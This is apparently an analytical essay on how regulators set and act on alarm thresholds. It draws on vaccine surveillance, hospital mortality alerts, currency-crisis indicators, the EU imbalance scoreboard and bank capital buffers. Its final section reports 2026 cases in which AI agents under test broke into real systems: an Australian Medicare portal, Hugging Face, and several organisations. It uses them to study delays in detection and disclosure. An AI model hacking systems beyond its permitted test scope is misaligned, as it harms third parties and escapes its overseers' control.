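The real signal concerned a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, which raised the risk of fever-related seizures in young children. Trials had already shown that it caused more fevers than separate injections, but when it was licensed nobody knew whether it also caused more seizures, according to *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*. The finding that it did led to a change in national vaccination policy. A rule that automatically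 suspended a vaccine at every signal would have been wrong nine times out of ten.

Chance probably explains only a few of the nine false signals. Five vaccines with five to seven outcomes each make 25 to 35 tests. If each test had the conventional 5% probability of a false signal over its whole run, chance would produce one or two. Yih and colleagues listed chance among the causes, along with poorly estimated background rates, changes over time in how often a disease occurred or how doctors coded it, unsuitable comparison groups and coding errors. They had since corrected some of these faults but thought others would affect any system of this kind.

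Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) measured how much each kind of error contributes in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*. They used American health records from the 2009–10 swine flu vaccination campaign and chose 93 outcomes that the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe or hepatitis C. Any signal for one of these was therefore a false alarm. They checked the data monthly for nine months, comparing vaccinated people with patients from the previous year, and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

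| Correction applied | False-alarm rate, comparison with previous year | False-alarm rate, comparison of each patient with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Bias correction only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

The bias correction uses the outcomes known to be harmless to estimate how far the comparison is typically off, then allows for an error of that size. When vaccinated people were compared with the previous year's patients, it helped more than MaxSPRT. The right-hand column shows the results of comparing each patient's weeks just after vaccination with the same patient's other weeks. This removes the effects of age, general health and most other differences between people, and the false-alarm rate was acceptable without any correction. Choosing a better comparison therefore helped more than either statistical method. Leite (2018)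 reviewed 31 near-real-time vaccine systems and found that only 75% of studies dealt with confounding, meaning differences between the groups that have nothing to do with the vaccine.

More recent signals have been harder to classify. On 13 January 2023 the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that the Datalink had picked up a possible rise in strokes among people aged 65 and over in the 21 days after Pfizer-BioNTech's updated COVID-19 booster. *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* reports that the signal weakened over eight weeks and met the criteria only intermittently. *Ischemic stroke after COVID-19 bivalent vaccine administration* reports that the FDA, the European Medicines Agency and a French analysis found no increased risk in their own data. These checks against independent databases made it clear that the signal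 was very probably a false alarm.

For the shingles vaccine Shingrix, the Datalink showed a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, early in the rollout. Gandhi and colleagues, who work for Pfizer, cite this as a false positive because the raised risk did not last. But the FDA added a warning about the syndrome to Shingrix's label in 2021, after a study of older patients on Medicare. A signal that fades may have been noise or a small real risk that looked much larger at first. Classifying signals only as true or false leaves out the second possibility.

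Drug monitoring has a similar record. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* describes a pilot that reviewed around 500 statistical signals from British general practice records and closed more than 400 of them at the first stage of checking.

These records can count false alarms but not misses, because a side effect that produces no signal leaves nothing to investigate. Testing a system on old data, fed in as though it were arriving week by week, partly addresses this. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the Datalink's developers did this before its rapid monitoring went live, and that the system readily found the link between an early rotavirus vaccine and a dangerous bowel obstruction. The test shows that the system could find a problem its designers already knew about, but subtler problems are likely to be harder to find.

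### Deaths in English hospitals

Since 2007 a unit at Imperial College London has used a form of CUSUM to monitor death rates at every acute hospital trust in England (a trust is a group of hospitals under one management, or sometimes a single hospital). Each month the unit compares deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and operations with the number it expects. When deaths stay too high for too long, it writes to the trust's chief executive and copies in the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates English hospitals. One early alert helped prompt the investigation into Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care.

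*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016, or about 90 a year. The system sets its alert threshold so high that each chart has only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in 12 months. If each of 154 trusts had 122 charts, there would be nearly 19,000 charts, and chance alone would produce about 19 alerts a year. This is a rough upper figure, since not every trust performs every operation. It suggests that most alerts have a cause other than chance, though that cause might be a peculiarity in how a hospital records its patients.

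To find out what lay behind the alerts, the researchers examined the CQC's files on 204 of them from 2011 to 2013. The CQC had asked the trust to investigate in 154 cases. Trusts mostly did this by rereading the notes of patients who had died or been treated during the alert period, typically 24 of them. They reported the following:

- In 69% of cases, they found care that could be improved, such as late antibiotics or slow access to a scan.
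- In 25%, they thought that the failings might have affected what happened to patients.
- In 50%, they found problems with how staff had coded diagnoses, often alongside problems with care.
- In 13%, they found nothing to improve or blamed an unusual mix of patients.

Between a quarter and two-thirds of the investigated alerts were real, depending on what counts as a real problem. The lower figure is closer to what a death-rate alarm is meant to detect. The higher one is hard to interpret because nobody investigated hospitals without an alert in the same way. A doctor who rereads two dozen sets of notes looking for faults will probably find some at any hospital, and Cecil and colleagues mention an earlier study that found avoidable deaths at every hospital it sampled. The trusts were also investigating themselves, which could bias the lower figure downwards, since few managers want to report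 that their failings may have killed someone. Cecil and colleagues, several of whom belong to the unit that runs the alerts, say that a comparison with random hospitals is needed to tell whether the alerts find bad care better than other methods do.

The system misses some problems. Twenty of the 154 trusts had never received an alert, but the researchers warn that this does not guarantee good care, because a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms at 0.1% also limits what the system can detect.

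### Currency crises and the noise-to-signal ratio

Economists have a single number for comparing indicators with different error rates. In 1998 Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, proposed a warning system that follows monthly economic data and treats each indicator as signalling a crisis within 24 months if it crosses a threshold. Every month of past data then falls into one of four boxes:

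| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | A | B |
| **No signal** | C | D |

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of calm months with a signal, divided by the share of pre-crisis months with one:

[B/(B + D)] / [A/(A + C)]

An indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless because it signals as often in calm times as before a crisis. A lower ratio is better. For the incident rule with a threshold of 8, the ratio is 5% divided by 55%, or about 0.09. Dividing the odds of a problem before the crossing by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. With a 2% base rate, the odds rise from about 1:49 to about 1:4.6, the same 18% probability calculated earlier.

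Real indicators do much worse than the incident example. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) recalculated the ratios for 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995. The best indicator, with a ratio of 0.25, was how far the inflation-adjusted exchange rate had moved from its trend. Only eight of the original 15 indicators were informative. Falling share prices had a ratio of 1.59, so they signalled more often in calm times than before crises.

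A low ratio does not by itself make a good alarm. In the incident example, raising the threshold from 8 to 13 cuts the ratio from 0.09 to 0.004, but the rule then misses 94% of doublings. The ratio keeps falling as long as false alarms fall faster than detections, however many problems go unnoticed. Kaminsky and colleagues wanted thresholds that balance false signals against missed crises, but a regulator who only minimises the ratio can easily end up with an alarm that rarely sounds.

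Berg and Pattillo then tested the whole system on data not used to build it, from May 1995 to December 1997, a period that included the start of the Asian financial crisis. They combined the indicators into one estimated probability of a crisis for each country and month. With an alarm set to go off above 50%, the system raised six alarms, five of them correct, but missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months. When they lowered the cut-off to 25%, it caught 31 of those months but raised 52 false alarms, 63% of all its alarms. The incident table would predict this trade-off between missed crises and false alarms. A crisis followed 37% of the alarms at the lower cut-off and 24% of the months without an alarm, so the alarms provided some information, but not much.

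Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, tested an expanded version at the US Federal Reserve and found that it picked up weaknesses in Asia months before the 1997 crisis but often missed crises or predicted ones that never came. She recommended it as a diagnostic tool alongside ordinary monitoring of each country. Indicators also lose predictive value over time. Bespalova, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly…signals of currency crises*, chose indicators that worked between 1975 and 1995, but only four still worked between 1996 and 2002.

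Some of the false alarms may not have been mistakes. Berg and Pattillo point out that a government or its creditors might see a warning and act in time to prevent the crisis. The warning would then count as a false alarm in the statistics, even though it had helped. The same problem would arise if a developer noticed its incident count climbing and quietly withdrew the faulty feature before the regulator arrived. To classify such a crossing correctly, the reviewer has to find out what happened inside the company, not just whether harm followed.

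### What false alarms cost

The most visible burden is staff time. Between 2011 and 2013 English trusts reread 3,856 sets of patient notes because of mortality alerts, and the CQC typically kept a case open for 23 weeks. Clinicians did much of this work when they could have been treating patients.

A public false alarm can also do harm outside the review. The booster that set off the stroke signal in 2023 was protecting older people from dangerous blood clots linked to COVID-19. *Effectiveness of Bivalent mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines in Preventing COVID-19–Related Thromboembolic Events* estimates that, among Medicare patients aged 65 and over, it reduced these clots by 47% compared with the original vaccine alone. People who skipped the booster for fear of a stroke might have raised their risk of one. But the CDC would have lost a lot of trust if it had kept quiet and the signal had been real.

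False alarms also lead to missed problems through alert fatigue, in which reviewers who have seen too many false alarms stop taking new alarms seriously. If our regulator followed up only 44% of crossings, picked without regard to merit, it would catch about 24% of doublings in a quarter instead of 55%, even with the same indicator and threshold.

In the hospital files, the CQC pursued 11 of 25 new alerts (44%) when the trust had already received an alert for the same condition within the previous 12 months, and 143 of 179 (79%) when it had not. Fatigue could explain the difference, but so could sensible triage, since there is little point in opening a second case while the first is still running. The files rarely show which it was, because in 62% of all cases the researchers found no record of why the CQC had decided as it did. Trusts reported deficient care in 52% of cases with repeated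 alerts, compared with 75% of cases with a single one, which gives some support to the triage explanation. But the numbers are small, and a trust that has just finished one investigation may not look very hard in the next.

This is weak evidence of alert fatigue among regulators. A regulator could collect better evidence with little effort by recording its reason whenever it decides not to follow up a crossing. Imperial handles repeat alerts differently. If it has written to a trust about a condition in the past nine months, it sends any new alert on that condition only to the CQC. This spares hospital managers some duplicate letters, but it also means that a trust where deaths remain high hears nothing more from Imperial about that condition for nine months.

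## How official bodies set thresholds on imperfect measures

The regulator in the incident example could pick a threshold from a table because it knew the normal rate of incidents and what rate would be dangerous. Real authorities seldom know either. They usually have past values of the indicator, sometimes a list of occasions when things went badly wrong, and some idea of how much work a review takes. How they set a threshold depends mostly on which of these they have.

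### Five methods

| Method | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A percentile of past values | Many past readings, from several parties or several years | The EU's limit on what a country owes abroad |
| The level that best separated past crises from calm periods | The same readings, plus the dates of past crises | The currency-crisis warnings of Kaminsky and colleagues |
| A fixed policy value | An authority entitled to state one | The 1% and 3% limits for British inflation |
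| A change from the party's own baseline | A long, consistent series for each party | A country's debts compared with their own trend |
| A band with inner and outer limits | Enough data for two levels, and a rough cost for each response | The IMF's inflation consultation clauses |

An authority can set a threshold at a percentile of past values without any record of harm, so it can use this method for a problem that has never occurred. But the choice of percentile determines how often values will cross the threshold without showing that any crossing matters. If the threshold marks the top quarter of past values, a quarter of those values lie beyond it even if nothing was ever wrong.

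Fitting the threshold to past crises avoids this. The authority tries each possible level on old data, counts the errors and keeps the level with the smallest loss, which economists often write as

loss = *θ* × miss rate + (1 − *θ*) × false-alarm rate

where *θ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on misses. Of the four levels in the incident table, equal weights favour a threshold of 6 incidents. A regulator who gives false alarms four times the weight of misses would choose 8, and one who gives them nine times the weight would choose 10. The data alone can't settle the matter, because someone has to choose *θ*. (Minimising the noise-to-signal ratio hides this choice, but does not remove it.)

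The method also needs a list of past crises with dates, and the dates are hard to agree on. *The usefulness of the scoreboard of the macroeconomic imbalances procedure* (2015) describes the trouble with dating a crisis by the start of an international rescue programme. The programme usually begins after the crisis does, and there may be no programme at all if a central bank ends the crisis by promising to do whatever it takes. An AI regulator is in a harder position because it has no long list of AI disasters to fit a threshold to.

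A fixed policy value is easy to remember and hard to change without anyone noticing, but it may reflect what politicians once agreed on more than where danger begins. Comparing each party with its own baseline is fairer when parties differ for harmless reasons. However, if a party gets worse slowly, its baseline gets worse too, and a party that got worse some time ago and stayed there shows no change.

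### The EU scoreboard

The European Union's Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure is designed to spot economic trouble, such as a housing boom or heavy foreign borrowing, before it turns into a crisis. It dates from 2011, when several euro countries were in crisis. Every autumn the European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes an Alert Mechanism Report that compares 13 headline indicators for each of the 27 member states with set thresholds. The Commission then chooses some states for an in-depth review of their economies.

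The legal basis, *Regulation (EU) No 1176/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), uses thresholds "to serve as alert levels" and forbids the Commission to draw conclusions from "a mechanical reading of the scoreboard indicators". In the introductory recitals, which explain the law's purpose, the European Parliament and Council added that crossing a threshold need not mean that an imbalance is emerging, and that a review should begin without presuming that one exists.

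Crossings oblige the Commission only to say in its annual report whether they signify the possible emergence of imbalances. It must carry out an in-depth review only of states that it considers to be affected or at risk, so the duty to review depends on its judgement. The scoreboard is therefore looser than the Bank of England's open-letter rule, under which inflation of 3.1% is enough to require a letter.

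The thresholds below come from the European Commission's *Scoreboard* page. The counts come from the Commission's *Alert Mechanism Report 2026* (2025), which used 2024 data.

| Headline indicator | Threshold | States beyond it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit labour costs, three-year change | +9% (euro area), +12% (others) | 24 |
| Government debt | 60% of GDP | 12 |
| Export performance against advanced economies, three-year change | −3% | 9 |
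| Real effective exchange rate (prices relative to trading partners), three-year change | ±3% (euro area), ±10% (others) | 8 |
| Household debt | 55% of GDP | 8 |
| Company debt | 85% of GDP | 8 |
| Current account balance (roughly, trade plus income from abroad), three-year average | −4% and +6% of GDP | 7 |
| Net international investment position (what a country owns abroad minus what it owes) | −35% of GDP | 7 |
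| House prices, one-year change | +9% | 7 |
| Unemployment | 10% | 2 |
| New household borrowing, as a share of existing debt | 14% | 1 |
| New company borrowing, as a share of existing debt | 13% | 0 |
| Labour force participation, three-year change | −0.2 points | 0 |

### Where the numbers came from

Cuerpo, Hobza and colleagues (2012), the Commission staff who designed the original scoreboard of ten indicators, explained how they chose its thresholds in *Scoreboard for the Surveillance of Macroeconomic Imbalances*. They generally used quartiles, collecting past values of each indicator across countries and putting the threshold where the worst quarter began, at the bottom of the range, the top or both. They wanted levels that would avoid "excessive numbers of 'false alarms'" but still catch problems before they became entrenched.

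The limit on current account deficits shows how much judgement a simple percentile can involve. A country with a deficit is borrowing from the rest of the world or selling assets to it. Staff used data from 1970 to 2007 for most of the older member states, and from the early or mid-1990s to 2007 for the newer ones. They went back further than a decade because some countries' deficits had grown unusually large in the most recent decade, and a threshold based on those years alone would have treated such deficits as normal. The longer sample gave a limit of −4% of GDP.

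They then checked this figure against research on past crises. One study found that deficits in advanced countries had typically begun to reverse at about 4.1% of GDP. Another found that the deficit averaged 6.3% at the start of a large adjustment, and a third found that crises were seven times as likely once a deficit exceeded 2.5%. The 4% limit is well within this range, but an economy does not change in any particular way when its deficit passes 4%. The range is also wide, and Cuerpo and colleagues warned that countries varied a great deal.

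For the limit on surpluses, staff started from the top quartile, +2%, and added a margin of four points to reach +6%. They argued that deficits are more urgent, since foreign lenders can stop lending, and that a deficit country's troubles are more likely to spread to its neighbours. That is a reasonable argument for some margin, but it doesn't explain why the margin should be four points. Nine states would have exceeded a limit of +2% in 2024, but only Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands exceeded +6%. Germany, at 5.0%, was within the limit.

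The regulation requires the Commission to reassess the scoreboard regularly and publish any changes. The Commission has since tightened the exchange-rate limit for euro countries from 5% to 3%, and replaced a 6% limit on inflation-adjusted house prices with a 9% limit on unadjusted ones. The limits on unit labour costs are the same as in 2012.

In *The European Commission's Scoreboard of Macroeconomic Imbalances*, Knedlik inferred the Commission's preferences from its thresholds. He estimated which thresholds would have been best for different weights on misses and false alarms, and found that the Commission's were generally low, which produces more alarms. This is defensible for a first filter, because the Commission can read a country's figures quickly. The in-depth review takes more work, and at that step the Commission filters by judgement.

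### Twenty-four crossings and seven reviews

Unit labour cost is what employers pay for the labour in each unit of output. It rises when wages grow faster than productivity, and a large rise can make a country's exports too expensive. In 2024, 24 of the 27 member states were beyond the threshold, and only Denmark, Greece and Italy were within it. For in-depth reviews in 2026, the Commission chose five of the states beyond the threshold (Hungary, the Netherlands, Romania, Slovakia and Sweden) and two of the three within it (Greece and Italy).

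High inflation in 2022 and 2023 had pushed up wages almost everywhere, while the limits had stayed at their 2012 level. A limit based on the top quartile of a calmer period will flag more than a quarter of countries under those conditions. The underlying figures were still informative, because the increase among states beyond the limit ranged from 10.7% in Finland to 51.0% in Romania. A 30% limit would have flagged eight states, including Romania and Hungary.

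The number of thresholds a state had crossed does not seem to explain much about which states the Commission reviewed. The 2024 figures contain 93 crossings, with at least one in every member state. The reviewed states had an average of 3.9, compared with 3.3 for the rest. Cyprus crossed six thresholds and was not reviewed, while Italy crossed only the one for government debt and was. A rule requiring a review of every state with four or more crossings would have covered 12 countries but missed Hungary, Italy and Romania, which the Commission did review.

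The results of the reviews make such a rule look worse. In its *Conclusions on the 2026 in-depth reviews under the macroeconomic imbalance procedure* (2026), the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, took note of the following verdicts:

| State | Thresholds crossed in 2024 | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 6 | No longer has imbalances |
| Greece | 5 | No longer has imbalances |
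| Sweden | 4 | No longer has imbalances |
| Slovakia | 5 | Imbalances |
| Hungary | 3 | Imbalances |
| Italy | 1 | Imbalances |
| Romania | 3 | Excessive imbalances |

The three states that the Commission cleared had crossed more thresholds on average than the four it did not clear. Seven cases are too few to prove much, and the reviewers had newer data. They had also chosen these states themselves, and nobody studied the other 20 as thoroughly that year. But the ban on mechanical readings seems wise, because a count of crossings ignores how far a country is past a threshold and which way it is moving. Italy's debt was 134.9% of GDP, more than twice the limit, and Cyprus's was 62.8%, yet each counts as one crossing. Large foreign debts were shrinking quickly across the EU in 2024, and a country that is paying down its debts can stay beyond the threshold for years.

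The thresholds' contribution is unclear. In 2026 they added no states to the list, because the seven states on it were the ones where the Commission had already found imbalances in spring 2025. The Commission had better evidence about these states than any scoreboard could provide.

Bulgaria is the best evidence for the thresholds. The 2026 report did not call for a review there, but listed Bulgaria with Croatia, Estonia and Latvia as countries with developments that "merit attention". Bulgarian house prices had risen by 16.5% in 2024, more than anywhere else in the EU. Bulgaria was also the only member state over the threshold for new household borrowing, which was 21.1% of existing debt. The next report came out on 24 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Alert Mechanism Report* page. The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills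 shortages* lists Bulgaria, Hungary, Italy, Romania and Slovakia as due for in-depth reviews in the first half of 2027. Apart from Bulgaria, these are the states that did not get a clean verdict in 2026.

Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary* lists the Commission's reasons as a widening current account deficit, worsening cost competitiveness, and rapidly rising house prices alongside heavy household borrowing. All but the first match thresholds that Bulgaria had crossed a year earlier, when its current account deficit had averaged only 1.7% of GDP, well inside the limit. The Commission can learn where to look from a threshold that only one country crosses, but it learns very little when 24 cross it. It is less clear whether the thresholds were necessary, because the Commission's economists would presumably have noticed a 16.5% rise in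 house prices without them.

The Hungarian news site Infostart notes in *Jövőre az Európai Bizottság átfogó vizsgálatba kezd Magyarországon* (2026) that crossing a threshold still brings no sanction or automatic censure under the 2027 report. The regulation does provide for tougher steps after a review finds excessive imbalances.

### The credit-to-GDP gap

Bank regulators face a similar problem, but their rule also links the indicator to a suggested response. Lending booms often precede banking crises. After the crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. When credit grows too fast, the national authority tells banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. When the banking system is in trouble, the authority lowers the requirement so that banks can take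 losses and keep lending.

To decide when credit is growing too fast, the Committee's 2010 guidance uses the **credit-to-GDP gap**. This is the debt of households and non-financial companies as a percentage of GDP, minus the long-run trend of that percentage. If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 points. The trend comes from a statistical method called the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which chooses the trend values *τ* that minimise

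Σ(*y*ₜ − *τ*ₜ)² + *λ* Σ[(*τ*ₜ₊₁ − *τ*ₜ) − (*τ*ₜ − *τ*ₜ₋₁)]²

where *y* is the actual ratio in each quarter. The first sum grows when the trend strays from the data, and the second when the trend bends. The number *λ* sets the balance between them. Economists normally use 1,600 for quarterly data, but the Committee chose 400,000, which gives a much stiffer line, on the assumption that credit cycles last about four times as long as ordinary business cycles. Each quarter the authority recalculates the trend from the data available up to that point.

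The guide then converts the gap, *g*, into an extra capital requirement, expressed as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, with the riskier ones counting for more):

- If *g* is below 2 points, the add-on is zero.
- If *g* is between 2 and 10, the add-on is 2.5% × (*g* − 2)/8.
- If *g* is above 10, the add-on is 2.5%.

At a gap of 6 the add-on is 2.5% × 4/8, or 1.25%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another £1.25 billion of capital.

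This guide combines three of the five methods. The gap measures each country against its own baseline. The Committee chose 2 and 10 based on past banking crises, so that the buffer would start to build a few years before a serious crisis and reach its maximum before the crisis began. The two levels form a band, and the add-on increases gradually within it. A measurement error of one point therefore changes the add-on by about 0.3 percentage points, whereas with a single threshold the same error could trigger or remove the entire add-on.

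### Why authorities depart from the guide

The Committee told authorities to treat the guide as a common starting point, to use judgement and to explain their decisions. One reason for using judgement is that the gap can widen simply because GDP falls. Suppose credit is 150% of GDP and exactly on trend, and GDP then shrinks by 4% while credit stays the same. The ratio rises to about 156%, and the add-on under the guide would be roughly 1.25% in the middle of a recession, a bad time to ask banks for more capital.

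The trend is also uncertain, especially at the end of the series, the only part policymakers can act on. In *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (2011), Edge and Meisenzahl compared the American gap as an authority would have calculated it at the time with the gap calculated using later data. The revisions were as large as the gap. Corrections to the credit and GDP figures explained little of this. Most of the revision came from re-estimating the trend, because later quarters show whether a rise in credit was temporary or lasting. With a gap of 6, a revision of four points either way would change the right add-on from 1.25% to zero or to the full 2.5%. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated that acting on a mistaken gap could curtail a large volume of lending, though it would raise loan interest rates only modestly.

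This criticism is strong when the gap is used to measure how excessive credit is, but weaker when it is used as an early warning. A warning has to come before a crisis, so it doesn't matter if the trend looks different ten years later. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, defended the gap in 2014 largely on its record as an early warning. However, the guide has to serve both purposes, because it sets the size of the add-on as well as its timing.

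A long boom also distorts the gap by pulling the trend up. When credit then falls, the trend stays high for years, and the gap is negative even if lending picks up again. This happened in Britain after 2008, and the guide implied a buffer of zero for more than a decade. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which sets the British buffer, therefore gave the gap little weight and raised the buffer to 2% in July 2023. The US Federal Reserve, whose guide also implied a buffer of zero, kept its buffer at zero.

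The pandemic changed how authorities use the countercyclical capital buffer. In March 2020 the Bank of England could cut its rate from 1% to zero, but many countries had nothing to cut because their buffer guides had stayed at zero. Some authorities now keep the buffer above zero even when risks are ordinary, a practice known as a positive neutral rate, which the Basel Committee supports but does not require. In effect, they have replaced a baseline with a fixed policy value and kept the credit-to-GDP gap as one piece of evidence among several.

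### Transparency, judgement and lobbying

Outsiders can recalculate both the EU scoreboard and the credit gap from public data, but they can measure departures only from the credit guide, which gives a single number. In 2023 the British buffer was two percentage points above the guide, and the Bank of England had to explain why. The scoreboard gives 13 separate results with no rule for combining them into a list of countries to review, so nobody can say how far the Commission departed from it when it reviewed Italy and not Cyprus.

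The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, responded to the 2026 report by asking for the procedure to be applied in a "transparent and horizontally consistent manner", meaning that similar countries should get similar treatment. It asked for equal treatment again in July 2026, when it adopted its conclusions on the reviews. The Commission could help by publishing a default list of the states that a simple formula would select, and then explaining each addition and removal. It would still be free to ignore the formula and, judging by the 2024 figures, would often have to.

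The two schemes also need judgement at different points. A mistaken buffer, unlike a mistaken review, immediately costs banks and borrowers money, so the authority has to use judgement before the requirement takes effect. For the same reason, it would be dangerous to apply the credit guide as an automatic rule, even though its formula seems suited to that use.

Lobbying is possible in both systems, though at different stages. The Council, which represents the governments that the scoreboard monitors, commented on the EU's thresholds. The generous limit on surpluses was convenient for some of those governments, although Cuerpo and colleagues give an economic reason for it and don't mention any government requesting it. The Basel levels apply the same formula to every country, so a bank that wants a lower buffer has to persuade its national authority that the current boom is sound. A published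 guide helps the authority resist, since the bank must explain why the number is wrong. But a guide that has been stuck at zero for years helps the bank, because the authority then has to argue against the formula.

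## Indicators that arrive late

A threshold cannot start a review until someone has the figures to compare with it. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training and testing internally broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent about spending on medicines for skin conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the government received an email about the breach 84 days later. Anyone who counted June's AI incidents in July or August would have left this one out.

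### Four stages of delay

The time between an event and a decision about it has four stages, and each needs its own remedy.

| Stage | Common causes of delay | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | Nobody is looking at the right records | Live monitoring and regular searches of old logs |
| Detection to report | The company is still checking its facts, or does not know whom to tell | A deadline and a contact who is on duty |
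| Report to publication | Security concerns, embarrassment, or no duty to publish | A rule on who publishes what, and when |
| Publication to decision | The reviewer waits for a meeting or has other work | A fixed date for deciding, or power to act between meetings |

Shortening one stage of the delay does not shorten the others. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to send the email. A law that gave companies three days to report an incident after discovering it would have shortened the 84-day delay by 26 days, while monitoring that detected the agent's breach as it happened could have shortened it by 55.

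The ONS collects prices on a schedule whether or not anything is wrong, so British inflation has almost no detection stage. AI incidents have no such schedule, so detection, the first stage, can last until somebody happens to look.

### Where the time went in 2026

Three developers' accounts of their own breaches contain enough dates to separate the stages, at least roughly.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected bodies told | Public | Longest stage |
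|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Detection (up to 55 days) |
| Anthropic's Claude models in three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Detection (at least 85 days for the earliest) |
| Google's Gemini in three companies | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September | Detection and publication (roughly seven weeks or more each) |

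OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed old training and test runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am at an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours later. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

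Anthony Albanese, the Prime Minister, made the breach public on 24 September, according to AP's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. The agency had closed the portal nine days earlier, so the last two stages need not happen in order. A confidential report is enough for the affected body to protect itself, but it doesn't help a reviewer elsewhere who relies on public information. Government agencies, like companies, can have reasons to keep a breach quiet. A Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about this one without mutual agreement.

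Anthropic acted much more quickly once it knew that its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be simulations. It found the breaches by reviewing 141,006 test runs. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic halted the tests on 23 July, found all three incidents the next day, began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had made contact with had not noticed anything. Almost all of the delay was therefore in detection, so a tighter reporting deadline would have made little difference.

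Google, by contrast, had no plan to publish, and might never have done so without a newspaper report. Irregular, the security firm that ran the tests for both companies, told the developers about the problem in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google says it notified authorities and made sure the three hacked companies knew. But it confirmed the breaches publicly only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google's reason was that its safety checks had worked as intended and the matter did not need an announcement.

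By comparison, reports on the UK AI Security Institute's test runs of 25–28 July came on 4–5 August, within eleven days. Testing AI models need not involve delays of several months.

The detections were also connected. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) explains that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, which led Anthropic to begin its own review two days later. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told the other developers within days. A chart of these breaches by date of disclosure would show nothing in the spring and a cluster from late July to September, though the known events began in April. The cluster would appear because companies had started looking, but readers could easily conclude that the models had suddenly become more dangerous. A trigger should therefore count incidents by the date they happened. It should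 also record the date of the report, because a regulator needs the gap between the two dates to estimate how many reports are still to come.

### Why the latest month looks too good

Suppose that 30 incidents happen every month. Reports of 40% of them arrive within a month, 70% within two months, 90% within three and all of them within four. On 31 October the regulator's records look like this:

| Month of incident | Actual incidents | Reports received so far |
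|---|---|---|
| June | 30 | 30 |
| July | 30 | 27 |
| August | 30 | 21 |
| September | 30 | 12 |

Incidents appear to have fallen by 60% since June, although the actual number has not changed. If September's incidents had doubled to 60, the regulator would have 24 reports, which would still look like an improvement on June and July. More data of the same kind would not help, because the count is always too low and the shortfall is largest in the most recent month.

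Nowcasting corrects for this by estimating the present from incomplete data. In its simplest form,

expected final count = reports received so far / share of reports that normally arrive by this point

Suppose the regulator starts a review at 20 incidents a month. It has 12 reports for September, and if those are 40% of the final count, the expected total is 12/0.4, or 30. The regulator may not know the share exactly, but the expected total is about 24 if the share is 50% and about 40 if it is 30%. All of these totals are above the threshold, so the regulator should start the review now instead of waiting until January for the last reports. The share would have to be more than 60% for the expected total to fall below 20.

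This range leaves out some uncertainty due to chance. If only 19 incidents happened in September and the share reported in the first month is 40%, there is about a 3.5% chance of 12 or more reports that month. If the share is 50%, the chance is 18%. Getting the share wrong is the bigger danger, but neither figure is much of a reason to wait if the review begins with a step that takes little work, such as a request for records.

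With 9 reports, the same shares give a range of 18 to 30, which includes the threshold. The regulator should then chase outstanding reports and count again on a fixed date, perhaps two weeks later. With 5 reports, the range is 10 to 17, which is below the threshold, and the regulator can wait for more to arrive. A review begins when the bottom of the range reaches the threshold, and a recount when only the top does. A hold pending review needs firmer evidence than the review itself.

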